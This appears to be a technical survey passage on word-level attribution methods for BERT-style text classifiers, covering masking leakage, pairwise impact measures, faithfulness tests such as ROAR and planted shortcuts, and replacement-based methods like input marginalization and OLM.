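A masked token is easiest to recover when it is part of a longer word whose other pieces are still visible. BERT's tokenizer splits "souvenir" into "so", "##uven" and "##ir". If a researcher masks only "so", the model can easily guess it from the other two pieces, even in a sentence where "souvenir" would be surprising. A method that masks one token at a time would therefore give each piece of "souvenir" a low importance score.

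Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, studied this leakage in a related task, which is to measure how probable a whole sentence is under BERT. The usual method masks each token in turn and adds up the log probabilities:

$$\mathrm{PLL}(S) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(s_t \mid S_{\setminus t}),$$

where $S_{\setminus t}$ is the sentence with token $t$ masked. They compared it with two alternatives. One masks the target piece and all later pieces of the same word, and the other masks every piece of the word. Suppose that the probabilities for the three pieces of "souvenir" are as follows (the numbers are invented):

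| Masking | "so" | "##uven" | "##ir" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One piece at a time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| The piece and all later ones | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.009 |
| The whole word | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.0000005 |

Masking one piece at a time makes a rare word look almost certain, while masking the whole word makes it look far too improbable, because BERT predicts each piece independently of its predictions for the others. The left-to-right scheme uses the chain rule of probability. For "souvenir", it multiplies the probability of "so", the probability of "##uven" given "so", and the probability of "##ir" given both. Its scores agreed best with word frequencies and with the scores of GPT-2, a model that predicts text from left to right. It also did best on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence of a pair. BERT-base scored 84.7 with this scheme,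 84.2 when single pieces were masked and 83.1 when whole words were masked.

Masking a word's pieces from left to right is a good way to estimate how recoverable the word is. But an attribution method that hides a word from a classifier has to mask all its pieces at once, since any visible piece can identify the word. Even then, the number of mask tokens gives a little information about the word, since three mask tokens show that it has three pieces. Kauf and Ivanova mention that fixing the number of tokens limits the possible alternatives. A researcher could avoid this by using a single mask token for every word, but this would shift the positions of later tokens.

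The effect of leakage depends on how often the tokenizer splits words. In the Brown corpus, a standard collection of English texts, BERT's tokenizer splits 8% of the words and RoBERTa's splits 25%. Rates that count tokens, like those in *Double Trouble*, may include some pieces that BERT could guess from the rest of the word.

### Perturbed Masking

A recovery rate shows that the context gives a word away, but it doesn't identify which words are responsible. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, measure this for each pair of words. To find how much a context word $x_j$ helps BERT recover a target $x_i$:

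1. Mask the target, run BERT, and keep the vector at the target's position, $H(x \setminus \{x_i\})_i$.
2. Mask the context word as well, run BERT again, and keep the new vector at the target's position, $H(x \setminus \{x_i, x_j\})_i$.
3. Take the distance $d$ between the two vectors as the context word's impact on the target:

$$f(x_i, x_j) = d\big(H(x \setminus \{x_i\})_i,\; H(x \setminus \{x_i, x_j\})_i\big).$$

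Doing this for all pairs gives an impact matrix with one row and one column per word. Both directions of a pair use the same doubly masked text, so a text of $T$ words needs $T(T+1)/2$ runs, or 210 for 20 words. When a word has several pieces, Wu and colleagues mask all the pieces together and average the impacts on them.

They tried two versions of $d$. One is the Euclidean distance between the vectors, and the other is the drop in the probability that BERT gives to the original word. For "hot" in the balloon caption, that probability is 0.9997 when only "hot" is masked. If masking "balloons" too lowered it to 0.30 (an invented figure), the impact of "balloons" on "hot" would be about 0.70.

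There is no list of true impacts to compare the matrix with, so Wu and colleagues checked whether it reflects grammar. They used it to build a tree for each sentence, linking every word to the word it depends on. On 7,422 short newspaper sentences, the Euclidean version got 58.6% of the links right and the probability version got 52.7%. A simple rule that always links a word to the next one got 49.5%, and a BERT with random weights got 16.9%. On a second set of sentences, the Euclidean version got 41.7%, but the probability version got 34.1%, slightly below the simple rule's 35.0%.

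The impacts clearly contain information about the sentence, but a measure can produce good parses without being a good measure of recovery. "Takeoff" might help BERT guess "balloons" without any direct grammatical link between them. The probability version seems better for measuring which words help the model recover a hidden word, despite its weaker parsing results, because it tracks the hidden word itself. The Euclidean distance can be large because the vector changed in a way unrelated to the word's identity, but it has the practical advantage of working on a fine-tuned classifier, which normally no longer has the output layer for predicting words.

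Perturbed Masking has the same weakness as leave-one-out. If either "air" or "balloons" is enough for the model to recover "hot", masking only one of them changes little, so both get a small impact even though together they account for nearly all of the recovery. Masking phrases instead of words can help, and the paper extends the method to longer spans to study how the parts of a document relate.

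### Comparing whole predictions

The probability version uses only the probability of the original word, so it can miss changes that matter for classification. Suppose that BERT gives a masked "dull" a probability of 0.05 whether or not some context word is visible. The other likely candidates are "boring" and "tedious" when the context word is visible, and "funny" and "charming" when it isn't. The context word's measured impact is zero, even though it determines whether the likely candidates suggest a bad review or a good one.

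A measure that compares the full distributions would detect this. Kajikawa, Isono and Wilcox (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension*, developed one to study human reading. They wanted to know how much information each word carries about the words still to come, so they mask everything from position $k$ onward and run BERT twice, once with an earlier word $w_i$ visible and once with it masked. The word's score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions, added up over the masked positions $m$:

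$$\sum_{m} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_m^{w_i+} \,\|\, q_m^{w_i-}\big).$$

Here $q_m^{w_i+}$ is BERT's distribution over the vocabulary at position $m$ when $w_i$ is visible, and $q_m^{w_i-}$ is the distribution when $w_i$ is masked. The divergence is measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2. For example, if unmasking $w_i$ changes the prediction at one position from an even split between two candidates to 99% for one and 1% for the other, the divergence is $0.99\log_2(0.99/0.5) + 0.01\log_2(0.01/0.5) \approx 0.92$ bits.

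Adding up the values at each masked position assumes that the masked words are independent, which Kajikawa and colleagues call a strong and unrealistic assumption. If "balloons" suggests "hot" and "air" in two gaps, and those two words only appear together, the sum counts the same information twice.

Their tests compared the scores with how hard sentences are for people to read. Summed over all words, the scores came to 303 bits for sentences with nested clauses, which are hard to read, and 251 bits for easier sentences built from the same kinds of words. The scores also improved predictions of reading times in all five sets of measurements. This suggests that the divergence measures something real about how words constrain each other. To apply it to recovery, a researcher could mask just one target, leave the words on both sides visible, and hide one context word at a time. Masking only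 one target removes the independence problem when that target is a single token, but the reading-time results do not validate this different use.

Both pairwise measures describe how much a word affects the prediction of other words, which can be a great deal even when the word hardly affects the label. They are best used to find which words have to be hidden together.

### Does a classifier still fill in masks?

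Most of the evidence so far comes from BERT used as a word predictor. A classifier is trained further on complete texts and might lose the ability to infer masked words. Madsen and colleagues think fine-tuning probably makes a model forget the mask token, while Mylonas and colleagues assume the opposite in their objection to [MASK]. The available measurements suggest that whether a classifier keeps this ability depends on the task.

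Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021), in *BERTnesia*, fine-tuned BERT-base on several tasks and measured how well it could still predict masked words in Wikipedia text. They froze each fine-tuned network and trained a new word-prediction layer on top, because fine-tuned models lack one. A lower loss means better prediction, and the right-hand column shows the loss as the geometric mean probability of the correct token.

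| Model | Loss on masked words | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| Ranking passages by relevance | 2.06 | 0.13 |
| Finding answers in a passage, some questions unanswerable | 2.78 | 0.06 |
| Finding answers in a passage, all answerable | 2.93 | 0.05 |
| Labelling names of people, places and so on | 3.76 | 0.02 |

The ranking model apparently lost none of its ability to recover masked words, while the name-labelling model lost a lot. The ranking model's small improvement probably isn't real, because the fine-tuned models got a new prediction layer trained on Wikipedia text and the original BERT kept its old one. This extra training could also hide some forgetting in the other models. Wallat and colleagues didn't test a sentiment classifier. Ranking may be the closest task to sentiment classification that they tested, since it also involves judging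 a whole text, but that is a guess.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, studied which layers are responsible for the forgetting. They fine-tuned BERT-large, which has 24 layers, on RTE, a small dataset of sentence pairs similar to SNLI. Then they restored the original weights of the top layers, one layer at a time, and measured how well the network predicted masked words. Restoring about 10 layers was often enough to recover the original performance, so the lower layers had kept what they needed for this task. Masked-word prediction worsened much less in successful runs than in failed runs, where the classifier did no better than always choosing the most common label. Severe forgetting is therefore less likely in a classifier worth explaining, which would come from a successful run. But the comparison covers only three runs of each kind,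 and longer training on a larger dataset could change the network more.

In *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT's vectors still distinguish, say, Apple the company from apple the food after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning hardly affected the lower layers, and it changed the upper layers less when the task was judging paraphrases than when it was labelling parts of speech. This also supports the view that classifiers of whole texts keep much of BERT's ability to use context, although the words in this test were visible rather than masked.

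Even if a new prediction layer can extract a hidden word from the network's vectors, the classifier's own output layer may ignore that information. In the removal tests by Hase and colleagues, blocking attention to the removed tokens preserved accuracy well, though it left no mask token to fill in. Filling in masks may therefore not have contributed much to the accuracy with [MASK]. But those tests removed at least a fifth of the tokens at once, which makes each one harder to guess than a single missing word.

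The substitution test checks the classifier directly, regardless of what its vectors contain. On present evidence, an ordinary sentiment or hate-speech classifier probably recovers some masked words, so a low masking score for a highly predictable word is weak evidence that the word contributes little, unless replacing it with a visible neutral word gives the same result. Masked fine-tuning, which adds masked texts to the classifier's training, makes the mask token familiar to the classifier, but the classifier can still infer the hidden word from the surrounding words.

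## How can a word score be checked when the true answer is unknown?

Scoring methods often disagree about the same word, and there is no list of correct scores to check them against. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows four methods applied to the same BERT classifier and the same film-review sentence. One method gives the word "eastwood" the highest score, two give it the lowest, and the fourth puts it in the middle.

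Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that there is usually no point in asking which method is correct, because each method compares the text with a different reference point, such as the text minus one word or a row of zeros. This explains some of the disagreement between methods, but a score is wrong under any reference point if it credits one word when the classifier uses only another.

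### Agreement with people, or with other methods

A word score can match people's judgments of which words matter and still misrepresent the classifier. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects what the model does. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT classifiers trained on film reviews largely ignore the rest of the text when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". An attribution that highlighted "dull" in such a review would seem plausible to readers even though the classifier had relied on the rating.

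*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) compared word scores with human markings of the supporting evidence on seven datasets, and also measured how much the classifier's probability fell when the highest-scored words were removed. On long film reviews, attention weights matched the human markings better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect and random scores got 0.259). But removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the probability by more, 0.187 against 0.129 for attention. On e-SNLI, though, LIME did better on both measures.

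Agreement between methods isn't reliable evidence that their scores are correct, either. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) scored 116 internal features of GPT-2 with three methods. The methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but their correlations with the effects of changing those features were at most 0.28. The study tested internal features of GPT-2 rather than words in BERT, but methods that share an assumption can share an error in any model.

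Researchers have therefore developed tests that need neither human judgement nor a second method. Each answers a different question:

| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Deletion curve, comprehensiveness | Does this classifier's output change when the top-scoring words are gone? |
| Sufficiency | Do the top-scoring words alone give the same output? |
| Remove and retrain | Do those words carry information that a newly trained classifier can't find elsewhere in the text? |
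| Planted shortcut | Does the method find a word that is known to decide the label? |
| Weight randomization | Do the scores depend on what the classifier has learned? |
| Random labels | Does the method favour certain words or positions when there is nothing to find? |
| Small edits | Does the same word stay on top when the text barely changes? |

Many of these tests compare LIME with gradient-based scores, which require access to the network's internals. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f(x)$ describes how the output responds to tiny changes in the vector $x_i$ of word $i$, and researchers reduce it to one number by taking its length or, in gradient times input, its dot product with $x_i$. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over $m$ steps on a straight line from a baseline $b$, such as a row of zero vectors or mask tokens, to the actual text:

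$$a_i = (x_i - b_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\right).$$

### The deletion curve

To draw a deletion curve, a researcher ranks the words by score, removes them starting with the highest-scoring, and runs the classifier after each step. If the ranking is good, the probability of the predicted label falls early.

DeYoung and colleagues define two measures of this kind. Let $r$ be the set of top-scoring words, $x \setminus r$ the text without them, and $f$ the probability of the label that the classifier predicted for the full text. Then

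$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r).$$

High comprehensiveness is good because removing the important words should weaken the model's prediction, and low sufficiency is good because those words alone should be enough to support it. Later papers sometimes mix the two up. For example, Kamp and colleagues describe them the wrong way round in their text, although their formulas are right.

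In the earlier example, "The film is dull and lifeless", the invented probabilities are 0.98 for the full text, 0.95 without "dull" and 0.40 without both adjectives. If $r$ is "dull" alone, comprehensiveness is only 0.03. If the classifier gives the one-word text "dull" a probability of 0.90, sufficiency is 0.08, which is fairly good. With both adjectives in $r$, comprehensiveness rises to 0.58. Redundancy therefore gives a short list of words a low comprehensiveness score even when every word on it matters.

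The result depends on how many words $r$ contains, so DeYoung and colleagues also average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens:

$$\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|} \big(f(x) - f(x \setminus r_k)\big).$$

Here $|B|$ is 5, and $k=0$ is the original text. If the probability is down by 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.50 at the five steps, the average is $1.17/6 \approx 0.20$.

These measures take little compute and can be applied to the classifier being studied, but they have the same weaknesses as leave-one-out. The classifier has to judge texts with words missing and, for sufficiency, a few words without the rest of their sentence. The measures are also circular when used to check leave-one-out, because a single word's comprehensiveness is its leave-one-out score. The word that leave-one-out ranks first must therefore score highest on a test that removes one word in the same way. More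 generally, a deletion test favours methods that remove words as the test does. This may partly explain LIME's lead on e-SNLI, where it averaged 0.437, compared with 0.180 for gradients and 0.081 for a random order.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to separate the loss of information from the strangeness of the altered input. Their solution was to train a new classifier on altered inputs, so that they are no longer strange. They call the method ROAR, for "remove and retrain", and used it on photographs. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text:

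1. Train a classifier and score every token in all the training and test texts.
2. Replace the top 10% of tokens in each text with [MASK].
3. Train a new classifier on the altered training texts, and measure its performance on the altered test texts.
4. Do the same for 20%, 30% and so on, and again with randomly chosen tokens.

If performance falls further than it does with random tokens, the method has found tokens that carry information about the label.

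When Hooker and colleagues blanked out a random 90% of each photograph, the accuracy of their original network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks trained on such photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from unfamiliar inputs, though on a deletion curve it would have looked like the effect of missing information. Masking a few words in a review changes the input much less, so the effect on text should be smaller.

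However, ROAR can make a correct score look wrong when the text is redundant. Madsen and colleagues give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose a faithful method gives "great" the top score. After "great" is masked, the retrained classifier can learn to use "liked" instead, so its performance may not drop, even though the score was right. Recursive ROAR addresses this by recomputing the scores after each round of masking and retraining. Once "great" is masked, "liked" should get the top score and be masked next. On a dataset of repetitive medical records about diabetes, only the recursive version could show that gradient scores were better than chance.

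Madsen and colleagues summarize the result as the area between the two performance curves, divided by the largest area possible. If $p_i$ is the performance at step $i$ with the method's tokens masked, $b_i$ the performance with random tokens masked, and $b_I$ the performance with everything masked, then for equal steps

$$\mathrm{RACU} = \frac{\sum_i \big[(b_i-p_i)+(b_{i+1}-p_{i+1})\big]}{\sum_i \big[(b_i-b_I)+(b_{i+1}-b_I)\big]}.$$

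A random ranking scores about zero. Here are the averages for RoBERTa over five training runs, in percent:

| Dataset | Gradient length | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews, single sentences) | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| IMDB (film reviews, full length) | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-3 (artificial stories with questions) | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

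Integrated gradients did best on the first three datasets and worse than chance on the last, although the uncertainty there is very large. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no method is best in general and that researchers have to test each combination of model and task.

ROAR's biggest drawback is that it tests scores on a retrained classifier instead of the one they were meant to explain. Suppose a classifier ignores the rest of a review whenever it contains "3 out of 10". An attribution that gives all the credit to the rating is faithful, but a new classifier trained without ratings would use the rest of the review and do nearly as well. Recursive ROAR would then score the words that the new classifier uses, which is a fair test of the method but not of the original score. The results apply to a scoring method on a type of model and a dataset, and can't show whether any single explanation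 is faithful.

The pattern of masking can also leak the label. Because the scores explain the correct label, "bad" gets a high score in negative reviews and is masked there, but it may stay visible in positive ones. A new classifier can then learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that this can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more. Their later work on masked fine-tuning cites the leak, the substitute model and the computation needed for retraining as reasons to train classifiers to accept masking from the start. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAR favours blurry attributions on images. It is unclear whether it also favours scores spread over neighbouring words.

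### Planting the answer

Bastings and colleagues create texts in which the tokens that determine the label are known. They add new tokens to BERT's vocabulary, insert them at random positions in copies of real texts, and label the copies by a rule based on those tokens. In the simplest version, a text containing "#0" always has label 0 and a text containing "#1" always has label 1. In a second version, these tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present. In a third, both tokens appear and whichever comes first determines the label. The altered copies make the training set 20% larger.

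Two checks confirm that the classifier really uses the planted tokens. On test texts that all contain them, the BERT classifiers were right at least 99.7% of the time, while classifiers trained only on the original texts got 50%, which is chance. Nothing else in those texts could have given the label away. A good scoring method should therefore put the planted tokens on top. The table gives the share of them that appeared among the top one or two tokens, depending on how many were planted:

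| Method | SST-2, one token | SST-2, token in context | SST-2, ordered pair | Range over three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.87–1.00 |
| LIME with [UNK] | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59–1.00 |
| LIME with [MASK] | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.58–0.99 |
| Integrated gradients from mask tokens | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.47–0.99 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.29–0.59 |

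The length of the gradient performed best, although it was the crudest method and can't show whether a word counts for or against the label. It did much worse on an older recurrent network. LIME was nearly perfect with one planted token but often missed one of the tokens in a planted pair.

LIME usually did better with [UNK] than with [MASK], which supports the preference of Mylonas and colleagues in the dispute about what to put in the gap. Bastings and colleagues, though, suspect that this is because [MASK] doesn't appear in training on labelled texts. All these results come from one training run per classifier, so small differences don't mean much.

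Integrated gradients did better than plain gradients on film reviews in recursive ROAR but much worse in the shortcut test. The two tests used different models (RoBERTa and BERT) and different measures. Recursive ROAR evaluates the whole ranking, whereas the shortcut test evaluates only the top one or two tokens. A method might rank a review's many mildly positive words sensibly and still fail to place a single decisive word at the top.

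Madsen and colleagues consider planted shortcuts the most valid of the earlier tests but point out that a model may behave very differently on texts without a shortcut. A more specific problem for methods based on masking is that a token inserted at random can't be guessed from the surrounding words, so recovery can't hide its contribution. LIME's 0.98 on a planted token therefore doesn't guarantee that it would find "fresh" in "a breath of fresh air".

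### Randomizing the weights

A score that explains a classifier has to depend on what the classifier has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests this for image classifiers by replacing the learned weights with random ones, either in the whole network or layer by layer, and comparing the new attributions with the old. If they look the same, the method must be responding to the input alone.

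*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) applied the idea to text and added a comparison between classifiers that differ only in their random starting weights. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) gives figures for both comparisons. It selected the top-scoring quarter of the words in each text for each classifier, then divided the number of words in both selections by the number in either. With a score based on attention, the overlap was 0.33 to 0.44 between trained classifiers and 0.16 to 0.27 between a trained classifier and one whose output layers were random. Two random selections would overlap by about 0.14. The scores therefore depend on training, but two equally well-trained classifiers still share fewer than half of the words that either selects.

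The second result isn't obviously a failure. If "dull" and "lifeless" are each enough for a negative verdict, one classifier may rely on "dull" and another, from a different training run, on "lifeless", so faithful scores would differ. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features carry the same evidence, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof doesn't cover attention in transformers, but a small experiment is consistent with its conclusion. Across five training runs of DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on SST-2, an attention-based score gave an unstable order for 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs.

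Passing the test is weak evidence that a method's scores are correct. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes depends on the task and the images. Leave-one-out should pass almost automatically because every score comes from running the classifier, but redundancy and recovery can still distort its scores.

### Scores that favour commas or early positions

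Kamp and colleagues tested whether a method shows preferences even when no word predicts the label. They made artificial texts of 20 tokens and labeled them at random. One dataset contained only periods and commas, another contained the words "table" and "the" and periods, and a third contained punctuation marks that each occurred once per text. They trained BERT and ModernBERT ten times on each dataset. Because the labels were random, no classifier did much better than chance. They then recorded which token each of six methods ranked first in 1,000 test texts.

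With no signal, the top token should fall on every position and every symbol about equally often. The Jensen–Shannon distance measures the departure from this, with 0 for a perfectly even spread and 1 as the maximum. These are the results for periods and commas:

| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Symbol, BERT | Symbol, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP (hides groups of tokens) | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
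| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

In ModernBERT, the plain gradient very often ranked the first token highest. The top tokens from integrated gradients were spread more evenly over the text, but were more often periods than commas. On the dataset of unique punctuation marks, ModernBERT had a lower average position bias than BERT (0.06 compared with 0.30) but a higher bias towards particular symbols (0.29 compared with 0.19), so it wasn't less biased overall.

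A faithful method can still favor the first token, because a classifier that has learned nothing may respond more strongly to that token. But for the same ModernBERT classifiers, the position bias was 0.66 with gradients and 0.07 with LIME, so a good part of it must come from the methods. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency didn't reveal any of this, because they were close to zero for every method on the unique punctuation marks. Removing tokens hardly affects a classifier that is guessing.

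These preferences seem to weaken when the classifier has a real pattern to detect. In a second experiment, the classifiers recognized almost perfectly whether three sentences described causes and effects. Each set of three appeared in all six orders, so the highest-scoring token should have fallen in each sentence position a third of the time. For ModernBERT on causal texts, the distance from an even split was 0.11 with partition SHAP and 0.01 with LIME. For BERT, the top token fell slightly more often in the last sentence. These numbers aren't directly comparable to the earlier ones because there were only three positions. A high score for a comma or an opening word is still suspect, particularly if the classifier was unsure, and it would be sensible to compare it with the same method's scores on shuffled texts.

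### Small changes to the text

Besides comparing LIME with leave-one-out, Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger test of leave-one-out alone. They altered 200 texts from each of three datasets in 18 ways and checked whether the top-scoring word changed. On average, it changed in 47.5% of cases for BERT and 46.5% for RoBERTa. It changed most often in full-length film reviews, at about 60%. The classifiers' labels, however, stayed the same in at least 98.8% of cases on every dataset.

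Averaged over the two models, the top word changed in 83.4% of cases after random words were deleted and in 69.2% after local shuffling, but in only about 3% after synonym replacement or translation into German and back. Deletion can remove the top word itself, but the measure may also be flawed. As written, the formula compares the position of the top word, so deleting an earlier word would count as a change even if the same word stayed on top. If the software follows the formula, the 83.4% is too high. However, translation also tends to move words around, so its very low figure is a reason to doubt that the software follows the formula.

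Paraphrasing also had a modest effect in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026), where a consistency score for BERT's SHAP explanations fell by 11 to 14% on paraphrased reviews.

Zhang and colleagues point out that scores can be stable and still mislead. A method that always chose the first word would pass nearly every stability test. Instability is more informative, since a word that loses its top rank because of a typo elsewhere probably wasn't far ahead of the others.

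### Predictions that the classifier can confirm

Kumar, Dixit and Shah (2021), in *Interpreting Text Classifiers by Learning Context-sensitive Influence of Words*, propose that an explanation should make predictions that anyone can check. For "he played a homosexual character", which a classifier labelled negative, their method identified "homosexual" as the most negative word and predicted that replacing it with "straight" would change the label to positive. Running the classifier once on the new sentence tests this prediction.

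Their method trains a second network to predict what the classifier will do when a given word fills a masked position. As a baseline, they masked each word in turn and checked whether the classifier's label ever changed. It never changed for 78.6% of the short reviews in the SST-2 test set with RoBERTa and 73.5% with BERT. In these reviews, a word's influence on the label may only become visible when another word replaces it, such as "brilliant" in place of "dull".

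## Does replacing a word with likely alternatives isolate its effect?

Deleting or masking a word leaves a text unlike those the classifier was trained on, and that alone can change the prediction. To avoid this, researchers replace the word with others that fit the context. The result of a single replacement depends on the word chosen, so they average the results over many replacements, weighting each by the probability a masked language model assigns to it.

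### Input marginalization

Kim and colleagues call their version of this idea input marginalization. It needs two networks: the classifier under study, and a BERT that still has its layer for predicting words. To score the token $x_i$:

1. Mask the token and run BERT, which gives every token $w$ in the vocabulary a likelihood $p(w \mid x_{-i})$.
2. Keep the candidates whose likelihood is above a cut-off $\sigma$, normally $10^{-5}$. The original token is usually one of them.
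3. Put each candidate in the gap in turn and run the classifier on the result.
4. Average the classifier's probabilities, weighting each by the candidate's likelihood.
5. Subtract the log-odds of this average from the log-odds of the original prediction.

With $\tilde{V}$ for the set of candidates that pass the cut-off, the average and the score are

$$m_i = \frac{\sum_{w \in \tilde{V}} p(w \mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{-i}, w)}{\sum_{w \in \tilde{V}} p(w \mid x_{-i})}, \qquad a_i = \log_2\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)} - \log_2\frac{m_i}{1-m_i}.$$

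The printed pseudocode leaves out the division by the total likelihood. BERT receives the mask token, which was part of its pretraining, while the classifier receives only complete texts.

[PAD] replacement gave a high score to the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun". Replacing that comma with the candidate "not" lowers the positive probability from 0.979 to 0.457, but "not" has a likelihood of only 0.002, so it lowers the average by about 0.001. The candidate "a" is more likely, at 0.009, and hardly changes the prediction.

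The cut-off reduces the number of classifier runs per token from 30,522 to an average of 791 at $\sigma = 10^{-5}$, and the scores correlate at 0.9999 with the full calculation. At $\sigma = 10^{-3}$, the average is 33 runs and the correlation is 0.9928. Always using the 100 most likely candidates gives a lower correlation (0.9823), because some positions have many plausible fillers and others have few. Even at the normal cut-off of $10^{-5}$, a 20-token sentence needs about 16,000 runs, compared with 21 for leave-one-out.

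The method also works for phrases. For two tokens, BERT first predicts one with both masked, then predicts the other with the first filled in. The pair's weight is the product of the two likelihoods.

The scores depend on the language model as well as on the classifier. When Kim and colleagues kept the classifier the same but trained BERT's word predictions further on film reviews, the score of "film" in one review fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and the score of "movie" in another fell from 0.631 to 0.321. They also tried giving every token in the vocabulary equal weight, but considered the resulting scores useless.

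### OLM and the glum film

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, developed nearly the same method in the same year. They call it OLM, for occlusion and language modeling, and use plain probabilities:

$$r_i = f(x) - \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{-i}, w).$$

They estimated the sum in their experiments by drawing 100 replacements per word from BERT. A word's OLM scores across all labels add up to zero, so in a two-label task, a word that supports "positive" by 0.2 counts against "negative" by the same amount.

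A companion measure, OLM-S, is the standard deviation of the predictions over the replacements. With $\mu_i$ for the sum in the formula above,

$$s_i = \sqrt{\sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\,\big(f(x_{-i}, w) - \mu_i\big)^2}.$$

OLM-S measures how much the prediction could vary with the word at position $i$, regardless of which word is actually there. A neutral word at a position with high OLM-S reflects the writer's choice, since other likely words would have changed the prediction.

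Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, works through the review "good film, but very glum", which a RoBERTa classifier correctly labelled positive with a probability of 0.98. These are some of the replacements that BERT supplied:

| Original word | Replacements (times drawn out of 100, positive probability) |
|---|---|
| good | good (34, 0.98), nice (10, 0.46), great (3, 0.41), bad (2, 0.0001) |
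| film | looking (11, 0.96), news (5, 0.02), idea (4, 0.001) |
| but | but (87, 0.98), and (3, 1.00) |
| very | not (22, 1.00), still (10, 0.87), very (10, 0.98) |
| glum | bad (26, 0.003), short (11, 1.00), old (5, 1.00), dull (5, 0.06) |

Deletion gives almost all the credit to "good", with a score of about 0.98. OLM spreads the credit more widely, and its highest score is 0.57. "Good" scores lower under OLM because a third of its replacements are "good" again and several others are also praise.

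OLM also counts "glum" as evidence for a positive review. The replacements "bad", "dull" and "boring" make up 34 of the 100 draws, and each reverses the prediction, so "glum" must score at least 0.3. The score is right as a comparison with what people usually write in that position, since this review would probably have been rated worse with another word there. It doesn't mean that the classifier treats "glum" as praise. Kim and colleagues report a similar case, in which "bit" counts against the negative label beside "disappointing" because likely alternatives, such as "very", would have made the criticism stronger.

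How much this matters depends on the task. On film reviews, OLM's scores correlate with deletion scores at 0.52 on average, and on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs similar to SNLI, at 0.60. On CoLA, where a classifier judges whether sentences are grammatical, the correlation is only 0.25. The formula requires replacements that are likely in the dataset, but BERT was trained mostly on grammatical text and chooses words that are likely in English. Its replacements therefore tend to make ungrammatical sentences grammatical and rarely do the reverse. In "John paid me against the book", for example, BERT often replaces "against" with "for", which makes the sentence acceptable. Among sentences that the classifier judged correctly with at least 90% confidence, Harbecke found an average score per word of 0.275 in ungrammatical sentences and 0.038 in grammatical ones.

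### The case for replacement

Harbecke and Alt argue for OLM but don't test whether its scores are more accurate than those of other methods, and they doubt that a general test of explanations exists. Kim and colleagues did run tests of accuracy, all on SST-2.

Their main test is a modified deletion curve. Removing the top-scoring words would again create strange texts, so they replaced up to 20% of the text, swapping each top-scoring word for one drawn from BERT's predictions. They then measured the area under the curve of the classifier's probability, which is lower when the probability falls early. Over 700 sentences, the area was 0.4972 for input marginalization, 0.5170 for replacement with [UNK] and 0.5284 for zero erasure (replacement with [PAD]).

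They also compared the scores with SST-2's sentiment labels for single words. Over 500 explanations, words labelled neutral had an average score of 0.053 with input marginalization and 0.175 with zero erasure. In 100 sentences, the ten words that input marginalization scored highest included 72% of the words labelled positive, compared with 64% for zero erasure.

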